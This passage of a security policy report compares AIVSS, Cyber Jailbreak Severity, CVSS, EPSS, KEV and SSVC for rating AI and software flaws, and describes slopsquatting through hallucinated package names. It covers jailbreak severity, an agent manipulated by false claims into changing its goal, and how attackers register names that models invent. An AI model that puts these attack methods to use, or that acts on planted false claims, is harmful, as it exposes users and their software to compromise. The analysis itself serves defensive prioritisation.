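No mitigation applies, so the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. A flaw that CVSS rates Low is now rated High. In a list that mixed the two kinds of score, it would rank above an ordinary software vulnerability scored 6.9.

Small judgments can change the score. OWASP awards the full point for Self-modification because the attack leads the assistant to update its own goal. But its general rule gives the full point only to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point to those that can change only their own prompts or configuration. A stricter analyst who awarded half a point would get 6.7, which is Medium.

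The CVSS part contains a more obvious error. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker must converse with the assistant. In CVSS, that metric refers to people other than the attacker, so if nobody else needs to take part, the value should be None and the starting score should be higher. If the designers of an AI score can misread a CVSS metric in a worked example, less experienced analysts probably will too.

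### What the formula implies

Let k stand for F/10 × T, the share of the remaining room that the agent's abilities fill. Before mitigation, the score is

B + (10 − B) × k = 10k + (1 − k) × B

This is a weighted average of 10 and the CVSS score, where k is the weight on 10. A more powerful agent has a higher k, so the flaw itself counts for less in the score.

For an agent with a factor sum of 9 and the default threat multiplier of 0.97, k is 0.873 and the score is 8.73 + 0.127B. The flaw's CVSS score, B, can therefore change the result by at most 1.27 points. A CVSS score of 1.8 is enough to bring the total to 9.0 after rounding, so an analyst would rate nearly every flaw in this agent Critical. The flaw from the worked case, with its CVSS score of 2.1, would also be Critical in this agent. Taken literally, the formula gives 8.7 even to a flaw with a CVSS score of zero, which harms no system.

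A sum of 9 is high, but the sums in OWASP's ten cases range from 6.5 to 9.5. At 6.5, the score is about 6.3 + 0.37B, where B is the flaw's CVSS score, so the flaw affects the result more than it does at 9. It needs a CVSS score of 7.2 to reach Critical, though 1.8 is still enough for High.

The ten cases show the same compression. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. Only one pair of cases changes order, although OWASP says that the uplift can significantly reorder findings. In that pair, a failure that spreads from agent to agent moves above an impersonation, and both are Critical under AIVSS.

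The order can change more when agents differ widely. A flaw with a CVSS score of 4 in the agent with a factor sum of 9 gets 9.2, while a flaw with a score of 8 in an agent with a sum of 1 gets 8.2. This might help an organization with many agents focus on those in which a flaw could do the most harm. AIVSS adds very little when ranking several flaws within one agent. If F, T and M are the same for all of them, the flaws keep their CVSS order, with more ties.

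Analysts can avoid some of this by rating the factors separately for each flaw, but OWASP is inconsistent about whether they should. Its three-point scale describes the agent's characteristics. Yet in a case about a malicious change to a software library, it gives zero for Language because the attack does not depend on language, regardless of what the agent can do. Two careful analysts could follow different parts of these instructions and reach different severity bands, especially when the CVSS score is low and the factors can raise it further.

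The mitigation factor has an even stronger effect, because it multiplies the whole total. For the agent with a factor sum of 9, it practically decides the band:

| Protections | M | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or weak | 1.00 | 8.7 | 10.0 | Critical, if the CVSS score is at least 1.8 |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.2 | 8.3 | High |
| Strong | 0.67 | 5.8 | 6.7 | Medium |

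If an agent's protections are rated strong, none of its flaws can score above 6.7, so none can be High or Critical. This is hard to reconcile with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a floor to which AIVSS adds risk. The malicious library has a CVSS score of 9.3 and an AIVSS score of 9.7, but an analyst who judged the protections strong would report 6.5. The same protection can also count twice. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action lowers the Autonomy rating, and the analyst may then cite it as a mitigation.

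Once an exploit is published, evidence of real attacks hardly affects the score. Active exploitation changes the multiplier by 0.03, which changes the score by at most 0.3 points. The difference between no known exploit and a published one is much larger. The flaw in the worked case would score 4.7 instead of 7.1 if nobody had reported an exploit for it. An analyst has to choose that lower multiplier deliberately, since the default assumes an exploit exists.

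AIVSS also offers little help in scoring flaws that appear only some of the time. OWASP recognizes that an agent's flaw may have effects only under certain random conditions and says that analysts should therefore consider probability, but the formula has no term for it. A more erratic agent scores higher on Non-determinism, which raises the overall score even if the erratic behaviour makes an attack less reliable. That may be right for an agent whose owner cannot predict what it will do, but an attacker who needs a model to repeat a mistake would find an erratic one harder to exploit.

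### OWASP's replies

OWASP anticipates some of these problems by describing AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distances between them. It therefore advises analysts not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. A difference still matters if it crosses a boundary between severity levels, as with 6.8 and 7.2.

This advice keeps users from reading too much into decimals, but the formula has already pushed most findings into the same one or two bands, and the advice does not spread them out. If only bands matter, the half point that moves a finding from 7.1 to 6.7 matters a great deal, because it puts the finding in a lower band. The formula also treats the ratings as measurements, adding them up as though half a point of memory were worth exactly half a point of autonomy. OWASP offers no evidence for these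 equal weights.

A better reply draws on OWASP's advice for findings whose uplift is much larger than their CVSS score, as in the worked case. OWASP says that the agent's circumstances are then the main source of risk, and that its owner should constrain it, for example by giving it fewer tools, shortening its memory or adding human approval. In OWASP's view, fixing only the technical flaw would not reduce the score much.

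This advice is odd for an ordinary bug, because a complete patch removes the finding. It fits a flaw such as deference to claims much better, because an owner can limit what an agent does after it accepts a false claim. In the worked case, reducing the factor sum from 6.5 to 3 would lower the score from 7.1 to 4.4 without changing the model.

AIVSS works best as a guide to how much freedom an agent should have. OWASP recommends a similar use, in which a committee combines the scores with its own judgment to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release. It also recommends that organizations repeat the assessment whenever they add a tool, a model or a memory store. OWASP is developing a companion method, based on SSVC's decision trees, for choosing which flaw to fix first.

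### How Cyber Jailbreak Severity works

CJS has a narrower purpose, which is to grade a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic published the early draft in July 2026, after working on it with partners in its Glasswing programme. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those partners.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the results to get a provisional level.

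Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what already available tools and information allow. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse of the results would have severe consequences. The gain is smaller if a model produces many possible attacks but only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

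Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a single technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic gives breadth its own axis because a broad technique lets an attacker repeat an attack at scale, and because a harmful operation often has several steps that a narrow technique would not cover.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0. AIVSS has no equivalent of discoverability, and CVSS deliberately leaves it out by having scorers assume that the attacker knows all about the vulnerability.

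If capability gain is zero, the analyst stops and records CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous and effortless jailbreak could score points on the other three axes even though it gave attackers nothing new. The rule depends heavily on how the analyst judges capability gain, since a gain only slightly above zero lets all the other points count.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the vulnerability in three scenarios. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak is more severe. The third is set in the present day, when Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The model does essentially the same thing in all three, but the available tools have improved by the third.

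A CVSS Base score for Log4Shell itself would not change in this way, because CVSS rates the damage an attacker could do through the vulnerability, which remains great on any unpatched computer. CJS rates how much the jailbreak improves the attacker's position, and so how much a developer would achieve by closing it.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the safeguards. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but is less concerned about vulnerabilities those models can find, because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them.

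Because the baseline moves, a rival's release of an equally capable model with no safeguards would lower the severity of many jailbreaks of Fable 5, perhaps to zero. Yet attackers as a whole would be better equipped. The lower severity is reasonable if Anthropic only wants to know how urgently to repair its own safeguards, but a government trying to judge the total danger would need another measure.

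Anthropic allows analysts to raise the provisional level if they think the axes underestimate the real risk, but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new vulnerability in common software, becomes worse in combination with other open findings, or exploits a fundamental capability and no remedy is likely soon. Companies that treat model faults as quality problems sometimes cite the lack of a patch as a reason to keep those faults out of the security process. In CJS, the lack of a near-term remedy is a reason to rate a finding as more severe, which seems better because attackers have longer to use it.

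### Who should own the scale

The rule against lowering a level prevents a developer from arguing a high score down afterwards, but the developer can still score the axes in its own favor at the start. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how breadth is scored, because it drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had called a jailbreak of its own model narrow, and narrowness reduces the score. Anthropic's interest does not make breadth a bad criterion, and CNAS, which has no model to defend, also includes it. But people outside the company have reason to ask who will do the scoring.

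Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and so has better contacts than most people who find a jailbreak. Even so, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Testers have an interest in developers taking their findings seriously, but this account still suggests that a scale each developer applies to its own models would not resolve the main disagreement.

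CNAS proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share their findings within the government and decide what to tell the public.

CNAS also suggests four axes of its own:

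- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one request, for many in one field or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout an agent's extended work.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, with a low rating for capabilities that are already available.
- Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

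The CNAS proposal overlaps a good deal with CJS. It mainly adds depth and a comparison across fields, since CJS covers only cyberattacks. A jailbreak that briefly yields expert material but fails during longer work might rank higher under CJS than under the CNAS proposal. Having two official scales would then create the same confusion that a common scale should remove.

The most useful part of the CNAS proposal may be the requirement to reproduce each jailbreak. In June, Anthropic complained that the evidence was purely verbal, and an independent test would have addressed that complaint whichever axes the testers used. But government ownership has its own problems. The administration that would oversee the testers had just restricted a model based on a report whose severity was in dispute. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, which may give it reasons to withhold some findings.

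An industry body is the third candidate. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the CJS axes. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US Congress. A scale that all six accepted would at least make their findings comparable, and no single company could adjust it to suit itself. But the members share an interest in low scores, particularly if governments start to restrict models with high ones.

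Software security separates writing the scoring rules from applying them, two jobs that these proposals tend to combine. FIRST owns the rules of CVSS, while vendors, researchers and public databases apply them, and anyone who disagrees with a score can publish the vector string and dispute a particular value. OWASP follows this model with AIVSS, publishing the formula and inviting corrections. A similar arrangement for jailbreaks would matter more than who owns the rules, provided that someone other than the developer could test the finding. It would be harder to achieve because publishing enough detail for outsiders to check a score might also help attackers.

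Even an undisputed score does not require a developer to act. CNAS therefore proposes matching the government's response to the assessed risk. Responses would range from fixing the safeguards, to limiting access to users who have verified their identity, to withdrawing the model from the public.

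## The case for ranking by evidence of exploitation

Attackers use few of the weaknesses available to them. *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal agencies, states that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of all vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier. Estimates vary with what counts as exploitation. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) puts the share at about 1%. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS, reports signs of exploitation against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, or about 5% of those with a CVSS score.

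A CVSS Base score does not reflect whether anyone is attacking a vulnerability. A team that fixes the highest scores first will spend most of its time on vulnerabilities that nobody attacks, and may neglect some that people do attack. CISA has seen widespread and damaging attacks that relied on vulnerabilities rated High, Medium or even Low, because an attacker can use one minor flaw to get into a system and others to gain control of it. Supporters of the third view therefore rank vulnerabilities mainly by what attackers are doing, or seem likely to do soon, and give less weight to severity.

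### What critics object to in CVSS

Critics have objected to the arithmetic of CVSS, to inconsistency among the people who apply it, and to how organizations use the scores. Only the objection about use leads directly to ranking by exploitation, because even a perfectly calculated and consistent score would still measure severity rather than exploitation.

The complaint about arithmetic applies mainly to older versions of CVSS. In version 3.1, the analyst picks values such as Low or High, and a formula converts each to a fixed number and combines the numbers into a score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 critique by Spring and colleagues that this formula lacks any empirical or theoretical justification. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* makes the same complaint. Choosing High over Low ranks two conditions without specifying how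 far apart they are, so the distances assumed in the formula need some justification.

The US standards institute NIST (2022) gives a possible defence of the formula, which is that users need not worry about its odd shape if it reproduces the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. CVSS version 4.0 relies on a similar idea because its scores are based on experts' comparisons, so the complaint is weaker against it than against AIVSS.

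Changes between versions cause a more practical problem. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) examines 113 vulnerabilities scored under both version 2 and version 3. Their exploitability sub-scores averaged 8.26 under version 2 and 2.89 under version 3. Much of the gap comes from a change of scale, as no vulnerability in the set scored above 3.9 under version 3. But someone who combined scores from both versions in one list would conclude that the vulnerabilities with version 2 scores were far easier to exploit.

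Wunder and colleagues provide the best evidence about raters. They asked experienced analysts which metrics and types of vulnerability cause disagreement, then had 196 CVSS users score four common vulnerabilities each with version 3.1. The participants disagreed about Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, a metric that version 4.0 has since dropped. They disagreed even on cross-site scripting, one of the most familiar flaws in web software, in which an attacker gets a page to run code in another visitor's browser.

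Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. Each person had several chances to change a rating, so the share of individual ratings that changed was probably lower. The 59 were also volunteers. Still, a scale on which most people change some of their own ratings can hardly support fine distinctions between findings.

Better training might help less than expected. Wunder and colleagues found that errors depended more on the metrics themselves than on a rater's experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents, which 30% of the participants had never read. OWASP also misapplied one of the troublesome metrics, User Interaction, in its worked example for AIVSS. 80% of the participants considered CVSS useful, even though 85% considered it inconsistent.

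Raters can also lack knowledge of the software. The security team for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rated one of the program's vulnerabilities Low because the risk was small and exploitation needed unusual circumstances. CISA's analysts gave the same vulnerability a score of 9.1, which is Critical (daniel.haxx.se, *CVSS is dead to us*, 2025). Developers have reasons to prefer low ratings, but in this case they also knew the code best.

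Critics of how CVSS is used object that organizations treat severity as risk. Wunder and colleagues report that the 2018 critique also made this point, and that *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by the same group (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues), objected that CVSS ignores context and danger to human life, for instance when the flaw is in a medical device. Allor, a specialist interviewed by CyberScoop, blamed "blind faith" in a single published score. NIST's analysts often know little about how people use the software, so they assume the worst case, and auditors then demand a fix for everything above a certain score. FIRST's own guide also warns against treating severity as risk.

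In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci tested how well severity predicts exploitation. Their method comes from medicine, where researchers match people who have a disease with similar people who don't, then look back to see which group was more often exposed to a suspected cause. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), which uses the same design, explains that researchers usually report the result as an odds ratio. This is the odds of the outcome with the exposure divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

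Allodi and Massacci tested whether a high CVSS score predicts exploitation. They concluded that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by their high scores was no better than picking them at random, and that the existence of published exploit code was a better guide. The study used CVSS version 2 scores, and more recent figures are somewhat more favorable to CVSS.

### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS forecasts exploitation of each CVE anywhere in the world over the next 30 days. The system has changed a good deal since *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first version. That version forecast exploitation within twelve months of disclosure and used only 16 variables, so that anyone could run it in a spreadsheet.

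The current version of EPSS uses data about each vulnerability, including the vendor, the vulnerability's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any published exploit code (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). SANS, a security training organization, counted about 1,400 such inputs in April 2026. Because these include CVSS metrics, some of the raters' inconsistency presumably affects EPSS too, though the model can learn to give an unreliable metric little weight.

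The system also needs a record of what attackers did. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the developers had 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts for the third version, released in 2023. The fourth version added records of malicious software activity and detections on individual computers.

The model learns which combinations of inputs tended to come before exploitation using gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. The developers then calibrate the output so that it can serve as a probability. If the calibration is good, attackers will exploit about one in ten of the vulnerabilities that score 10%. FIRST publishes new scores every day, so a vulnerability's score may jump when somebody releases working exploit code.

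To test a rule for choosing what to fix, the developers apply it to the scores on a given date, wait 30 days and record which vulnerabilities attackers exploited. They then calculate three quantities:

effort = vulnerabilities the rule selects / all published vulnerabilities

efficiency = selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit / all selected vulnerabilities

coverage = selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit / all exploited vulnerabilities

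Coverage and efficiency need to be judged together, because a rule can get perfect coverage by selecting every vulnerability, or perfect efficiency by selecting only one that is already under attack. Empirical Security compared a common CVSS rule with version 4 of EPSS, with the EPSS threshold set to give about the same coverage.

| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
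| Fix every vulnerability above the chosen EPSS threshold | 6% | 47% | About the same |

Of some 239,000 scored vulnerabilities, the first rule selects about 121,000 and the second about 14,000. No organization runs all the affected software, but for a typical mix of products the second rule should reduce the number to fix by a similar proportion.

CVSS severity scores do carry some information about exploitation, although ranking by them wastes a lot of work. The CVSS rule catches three quarters of the exploited vulnerabilities, whereas a team that picked half of all vulnerabilities at random would catch about half of the exploited ones. Koscinski and colleagues likewise found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to vulnerabilities that attackers were later confirmed to have used. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* therefore goes too far when it says that the scores have no correlation with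 exploitation.

Empirical Security released the fifth version of EPSS on 15 June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version covers more than 318,000 CVEs and scores 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

Most of these figures come from people who build EPSS, and Empirical Security also sells related products. CERT/CC, whose staff take part in the EPSS working group, notes that only a handful of people can see the code and data, but it calls the published performance measures fairly good. Outsiders can check the forecasts against later events because the daily scores are public.

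An organization still has to choose its own threshold. The blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) calculated that a threshold of 0.1% would select nearly a quarter of the year's CVEs, while one of 10% would give a reasonable workload but miss half of those in KEV. The amount of work a given threshold implies can also change between versions of EPSS. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage*, it shifted when the fourth version appeared, probably because of the new data on malicious software. A team with a policy of "fix everything above 10%" would have seen its workload change for reasons unrelated to its own systems.

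### How a vulnerability enters KEV

The KEV catalog records known exploitation and does not forecast it. CISA created the catalog in 2021 and set three conditions for entry in BOD 22-01. A vulnerability must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

CISA gets its evidence from security companies, researchers, other governments, paid services that run decoy systems to attract attackers, and its own investigations of break-ins. Its analysts trace news reports back to the original source. If they aren't fully convinced, they keep an internal note and leave the vulnerability out until better evidence arrives. Somebody must have exploited the vulnerability against a real target, so published exploit code is neither necessary nor sufficient. Once the evidence is good enough, CISA aims to add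 the vulnerability within 24 hours.

The strict conditions make an entry trustworthy, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that a vulnerability is not being exploited. Attackers may be using a vulnerability that has no CVE identifier or no remedy, or their victims may not have noticed the attacks. Requiring a remedy makes sense for a list that tells federal agencies what to fix, but it excludes some of the flaws that defenders can do least about. A tendency in a model's weights could hardly meet that requirement.

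### A decision tree with deadlines

SSVC trees combine evidence of exploitation with other facts. With CISA's earlier version, analysts assessed whether exploitation was absent, demonstrated or under way, whether attackers could automate it, how much control it gave them, and how badly it would affect an organization's mission and the public's well-being. They then assigned one of four labels, from Track, for vulnerabilities that could be fixed through ordinary updates, to Act, for those that needed attention from the organization's leaders.

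On 10 June 2026, CISA put a simpler tree into a compulsory order for federal civilian agencies, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The tree has four questions. Is the vulnerability in KEV? Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network? Can attackers automate every step up to and including exploitation? Does success give them partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

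| In KEV? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major system upgrade | Next major system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
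| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Suppose an agency's public website runs on a server with a newly disclosed vulnerability. The vulnerability is not in KEV, but attackers can automate the attack and gain total control. The agency has three days to fix it. If CISA then adds the vulnerability to KEV, the agency must also check the server for signs that someone has already broken in. If the agency had taken the server off the public network before the listing, the deadline would have been 60 days. The CVSS Base score would be the same in each case because the vulnerability itself does not change.

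The tree ranks only partly by exploitation, since a vulnerability can get a three-day deadline before anyone has attacked it. Known exploitation shortens most deadlines, and exposure and automation serve as substitutes when there is no evidence of exploitation yet. The question about control roughly measures severity. Combining these factors seems a sensible compromise, because waiting for attacks would mean someone always had to be harmed first.

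SSVC's definition of "partial" control includes an exploit that gives the attacker a low random chance of total control. An analyst scoring a flaw that appears only some of the time can therefore take a low success rate into account, at least roughly, which the two-valued CVSS metrics hardly allow.

CISA says that its new directive, BOD 26-04, "supersedes and revokes" two earlier ones, as Toulas (2026) reports in *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days*. BOD 19-02 had required agencies to fix vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems within 15 days if they were rated Critical under CVSS and within 30 if they were rated High. BOD 22-01 had added deadlines, usually two weeks, for everything in KEV. With both revoked, these agencies no longer have to prioritize by CVSS severity. Carpenter, who has long argued for SSVC, notes that the CVSS score plays no part in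 the new deadlines.

Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and must follow the deadlines from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will hold cloud providers to matching rules from the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Its rules are stricter in that providers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. The directive doesn't cover national security systems or private companies, although CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organization.

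CISA answers three of the four questions for each CVE and leaves agencies to determine whether their systems are exposed. Carpenter warns that answers on automation and control have not traditionally been available for every CVE, and that few commercial tools can use them yet. Both answers also require judgment, so analysts might disagree about them much as they do about CVSS metrics.

A tree with five outcomes also gives only a rough order. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* found that SSVC separated the vulnerabilities in its data considerably less than the numerical scores did. Koscinski and colleagues found that so many vulnerabilities in their data fell into the same few groups that it was hard to decide which to fix first. An agency that must fix 40 vulnerabilities within three days still has to decide where to start, and it could use EPSS to do so.

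### Late, missing and local evidence

Attackers often exploit a vulnerability before evidence of exploitation can accumulate. Among the exploited vulnerabilities that CISA described in BOD 22-01, attackers were using 42% on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. Even a three-day deadline is too late to prevent the first attacks on half of them, though most organizations are not among the first targets. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* reports a more recent case in which attackers exploited a vulnerability in Marimo, a programming tool, less than ten hours after its developers published a warning.

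In *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (CSO Online, 2026), Houssaini, an executive at the internet company Cloudflare, called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated". Houssaini objected that EPSS relies on 30 days of historical data when AI has cut the time to exploitation to minutes. This is partly wrong, because EPSS forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days and can raise a score when exploit code appears, before any attack. But if both the code and the attack arrive within hours, a daily forecast will miss them.

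Koscinski and colleagues tested how much warning EPSS gives. They used 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months to compare CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and the Exploitability Index, a research system that estimates exploitation from a vulnerability's description and the product's history. The four systems agreed very little and rated different vulnerabilities as the most urgent. That alone is not a serious flaw, since CVSS and EPSS are supposed to measure different things.

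The result on timing is more damaging, because fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities had ever reached an EPSS score of 50% before CISA added them to KEV. A 50% threshold is high, and a sensible team would act on a much lower probability. But SCADA StrangeLove reports that a 10% threshold still missed half of KEV, which suggests that lowering the threshold would not remove the problem.

Some attacks never produce enough evidence. SCADA StrangeLove describes MongoBleed, a vulnerability in the MongoDB database software whose EPSS score stayed close to zero even though attackers had exploited it and CISA had listed it. The blog argues that EPSS is good at forecasting widespread, visible attacks and much worse at forecasting quiet, targeted ones. If the sensors that supply the record miss an attack, it counts neither as an exploited vulnerability nor as a failure of the forecast, so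 true coverage is probably lower than the published 75% or so.

KEV has similar gaps. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* recommends GCVE, an alternative identifier system, partly because it lets several sources report exploitation of the same vulnerability, which gives a fuller picture than KEV alone. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), points out that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that are exploited before being added to the catalog, or those that have no patch. The tree shortens some deadlines even for vulnerabilities that KEV does not list, but a patching deadline is little use when no patch exists.

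EPSS and KEV also don't account for the circumstances of the organization that uses them. A vulnerability may be under heavy attack across the internet but harmless to a company that has switched off the affected feature. Empirical Security concedes in *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* that EPSS does not cover what a company runs, which systems matter most to it or what protections it has. Empirical Security sells software meant to fill that gap, so it has an interest in saying so, but FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* also limits EPSS to the threat and leaves the rest of a risk analysis to other methods. BOD 26-04 adds one local fact, whether the system is publicly exposed, which is probably the most useful one.

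These objections don't make severity scores a better guide to what attackers will do next. Severity scores are also subject to delays, because people produce them by hand. CSO Online reports that the volume of new vulnerabilities forced NIST to restrict the detailed work on its database, including CVSS scores, to certain CVEs. The objections are still reasons not to use evidence of exploitation alone. VentureBeat recommends a filter that combines KEV, EPSS and CVSS, which a study tested on 28,377 vulnerabilities.

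### What the method requires

In April 2026, Anthropic advised security teams to fix everything in KEV first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score. Its Claude Mythos model had shown that AI could find software vulnerabilities much faster than people, and defenders needed a way to deal with the expected increase. An executive at Empirical Security told CSO Online that, as far as they knew, no other language model developer had explicitly endorsed such a system before.

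Anthropic's advice was about CVEs, which are faults in ordinary software that an AI model might discover or exploit. It did not cover flaws in a model's own behaviour, such as inventing package names or accepting false claims. Applying the method to those flaws would require several things that software security took decades to build.

Efficiency and coverage are both fractions, so analysts can't calculate them without counting the flaws. A CVE describes one known vulnerability, usually in particular versions of a product, but it is much less clear where one case of deference to claims ends and the next begins. If a model accepts a false security approval in an e-mail and another in a comment in a file, an analyst could record one flaw or two. If five companies' models do the same, the total could be one, two, five or ten.

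Each flaw also needs a stable identifier, so that people can use a report of an attack in one place to make decisions in another. EPSS scores only published CVEs, KEV lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, and CISA publishes its answers for the new tree by CVE. OpenAI doesn't give hallucinations CVE identifiers, so none of these tools cover hallucinations in its models, however often attackers use them. A model can also change while keeping its name, which would leave an identifier attached to behaviour that no longer exists.

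AI flaws are not the only weaknesses that lack a common system of identifiers. Roytman, one of the original developers of EPSS, told CSO Online that weaknesses in cloud services and in companies' own applications lack one too. Roytman proposes building small predictive models for each organization from data its security tools already collect. That might suit a company that runs many AI agents and keeps good logs, but a company with a handful of agents and no known attacks would have nothing to train such a model on.

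Records of attacks may be the hardest requirement to meet. The forecasting models that Empirical Security sells were trained on more than 19,000 exploited CVEs. Sensors can collect evidence on that scale partly because many attacks on software leave recognizable traces, such as a particular sequence of characters sent to a server. A false claim that persuades an agent may be an ordinary sentence, and often only the agent's owner or the model's developer could see it. A lack of recorded attacks on this kind of flaw would therefore be weak evidence that nobody is attempting them.

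Invented package names come much closer to meeting these requirements. Each name is a fixed string in a particular registry, so researchers can count the names and refer to them without a CVE. Anyone can check whether somebody has registered a name, and public records can help researchers estimate how often attackers do so.

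## Whether attackers use the names that models invent

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model invented and waits for a model to recommend it to someone else. Churilov points out that the attacker never has to contact the victim or the company behind the model, and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new user's first upload.

Repetition matters more than the overall error rate, because the attack works only if the model gives the victim the name that the attacker registered. Suppose that 10,000 programmers put similar questions to each of two models. The first model invents a package in 20% of its answers but never invents the same one twice. The second invents a package in only 4% of its answers, but always with the same name. An attacker who registers one of the first model's names will reach nobody, while one who registers the second model's name can reach 400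 people.

### How the problem came to light

Security researchers described the attack before it had a name. The software developer Nesbitt (2025) writes that Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented attacks of this kind in 2023. In early 2024 Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package instead of a real tool from the AI company Hugging Face, and uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the invented name. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the empty package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

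Some of that demand may not have come directly from models. Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects, and people who followed those instructions would have downloaded the package without consulting a model. The test still showed that an invented name can attract many installations.

The word "slopsquatting" came from a conversation in April 2025 between Nesbitt and Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing the errors that registries log when someone requests a missing package, because those logs could show which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Larson with coining the word and Nesbitt with spreading it.

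Later measurements build on *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 study in which Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples. They found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Of the invented names, 81% were each invented by only one model, which limits how many people an attacker could reach by registering one name.

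Spracklen and colleagues also ran prompts ten times each to see whether the invented names came back. According to TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware*, 43% of the names appeared every time and 58% appeared more than once. Despite its headline, the article reported no confirmed cases of such an attack.

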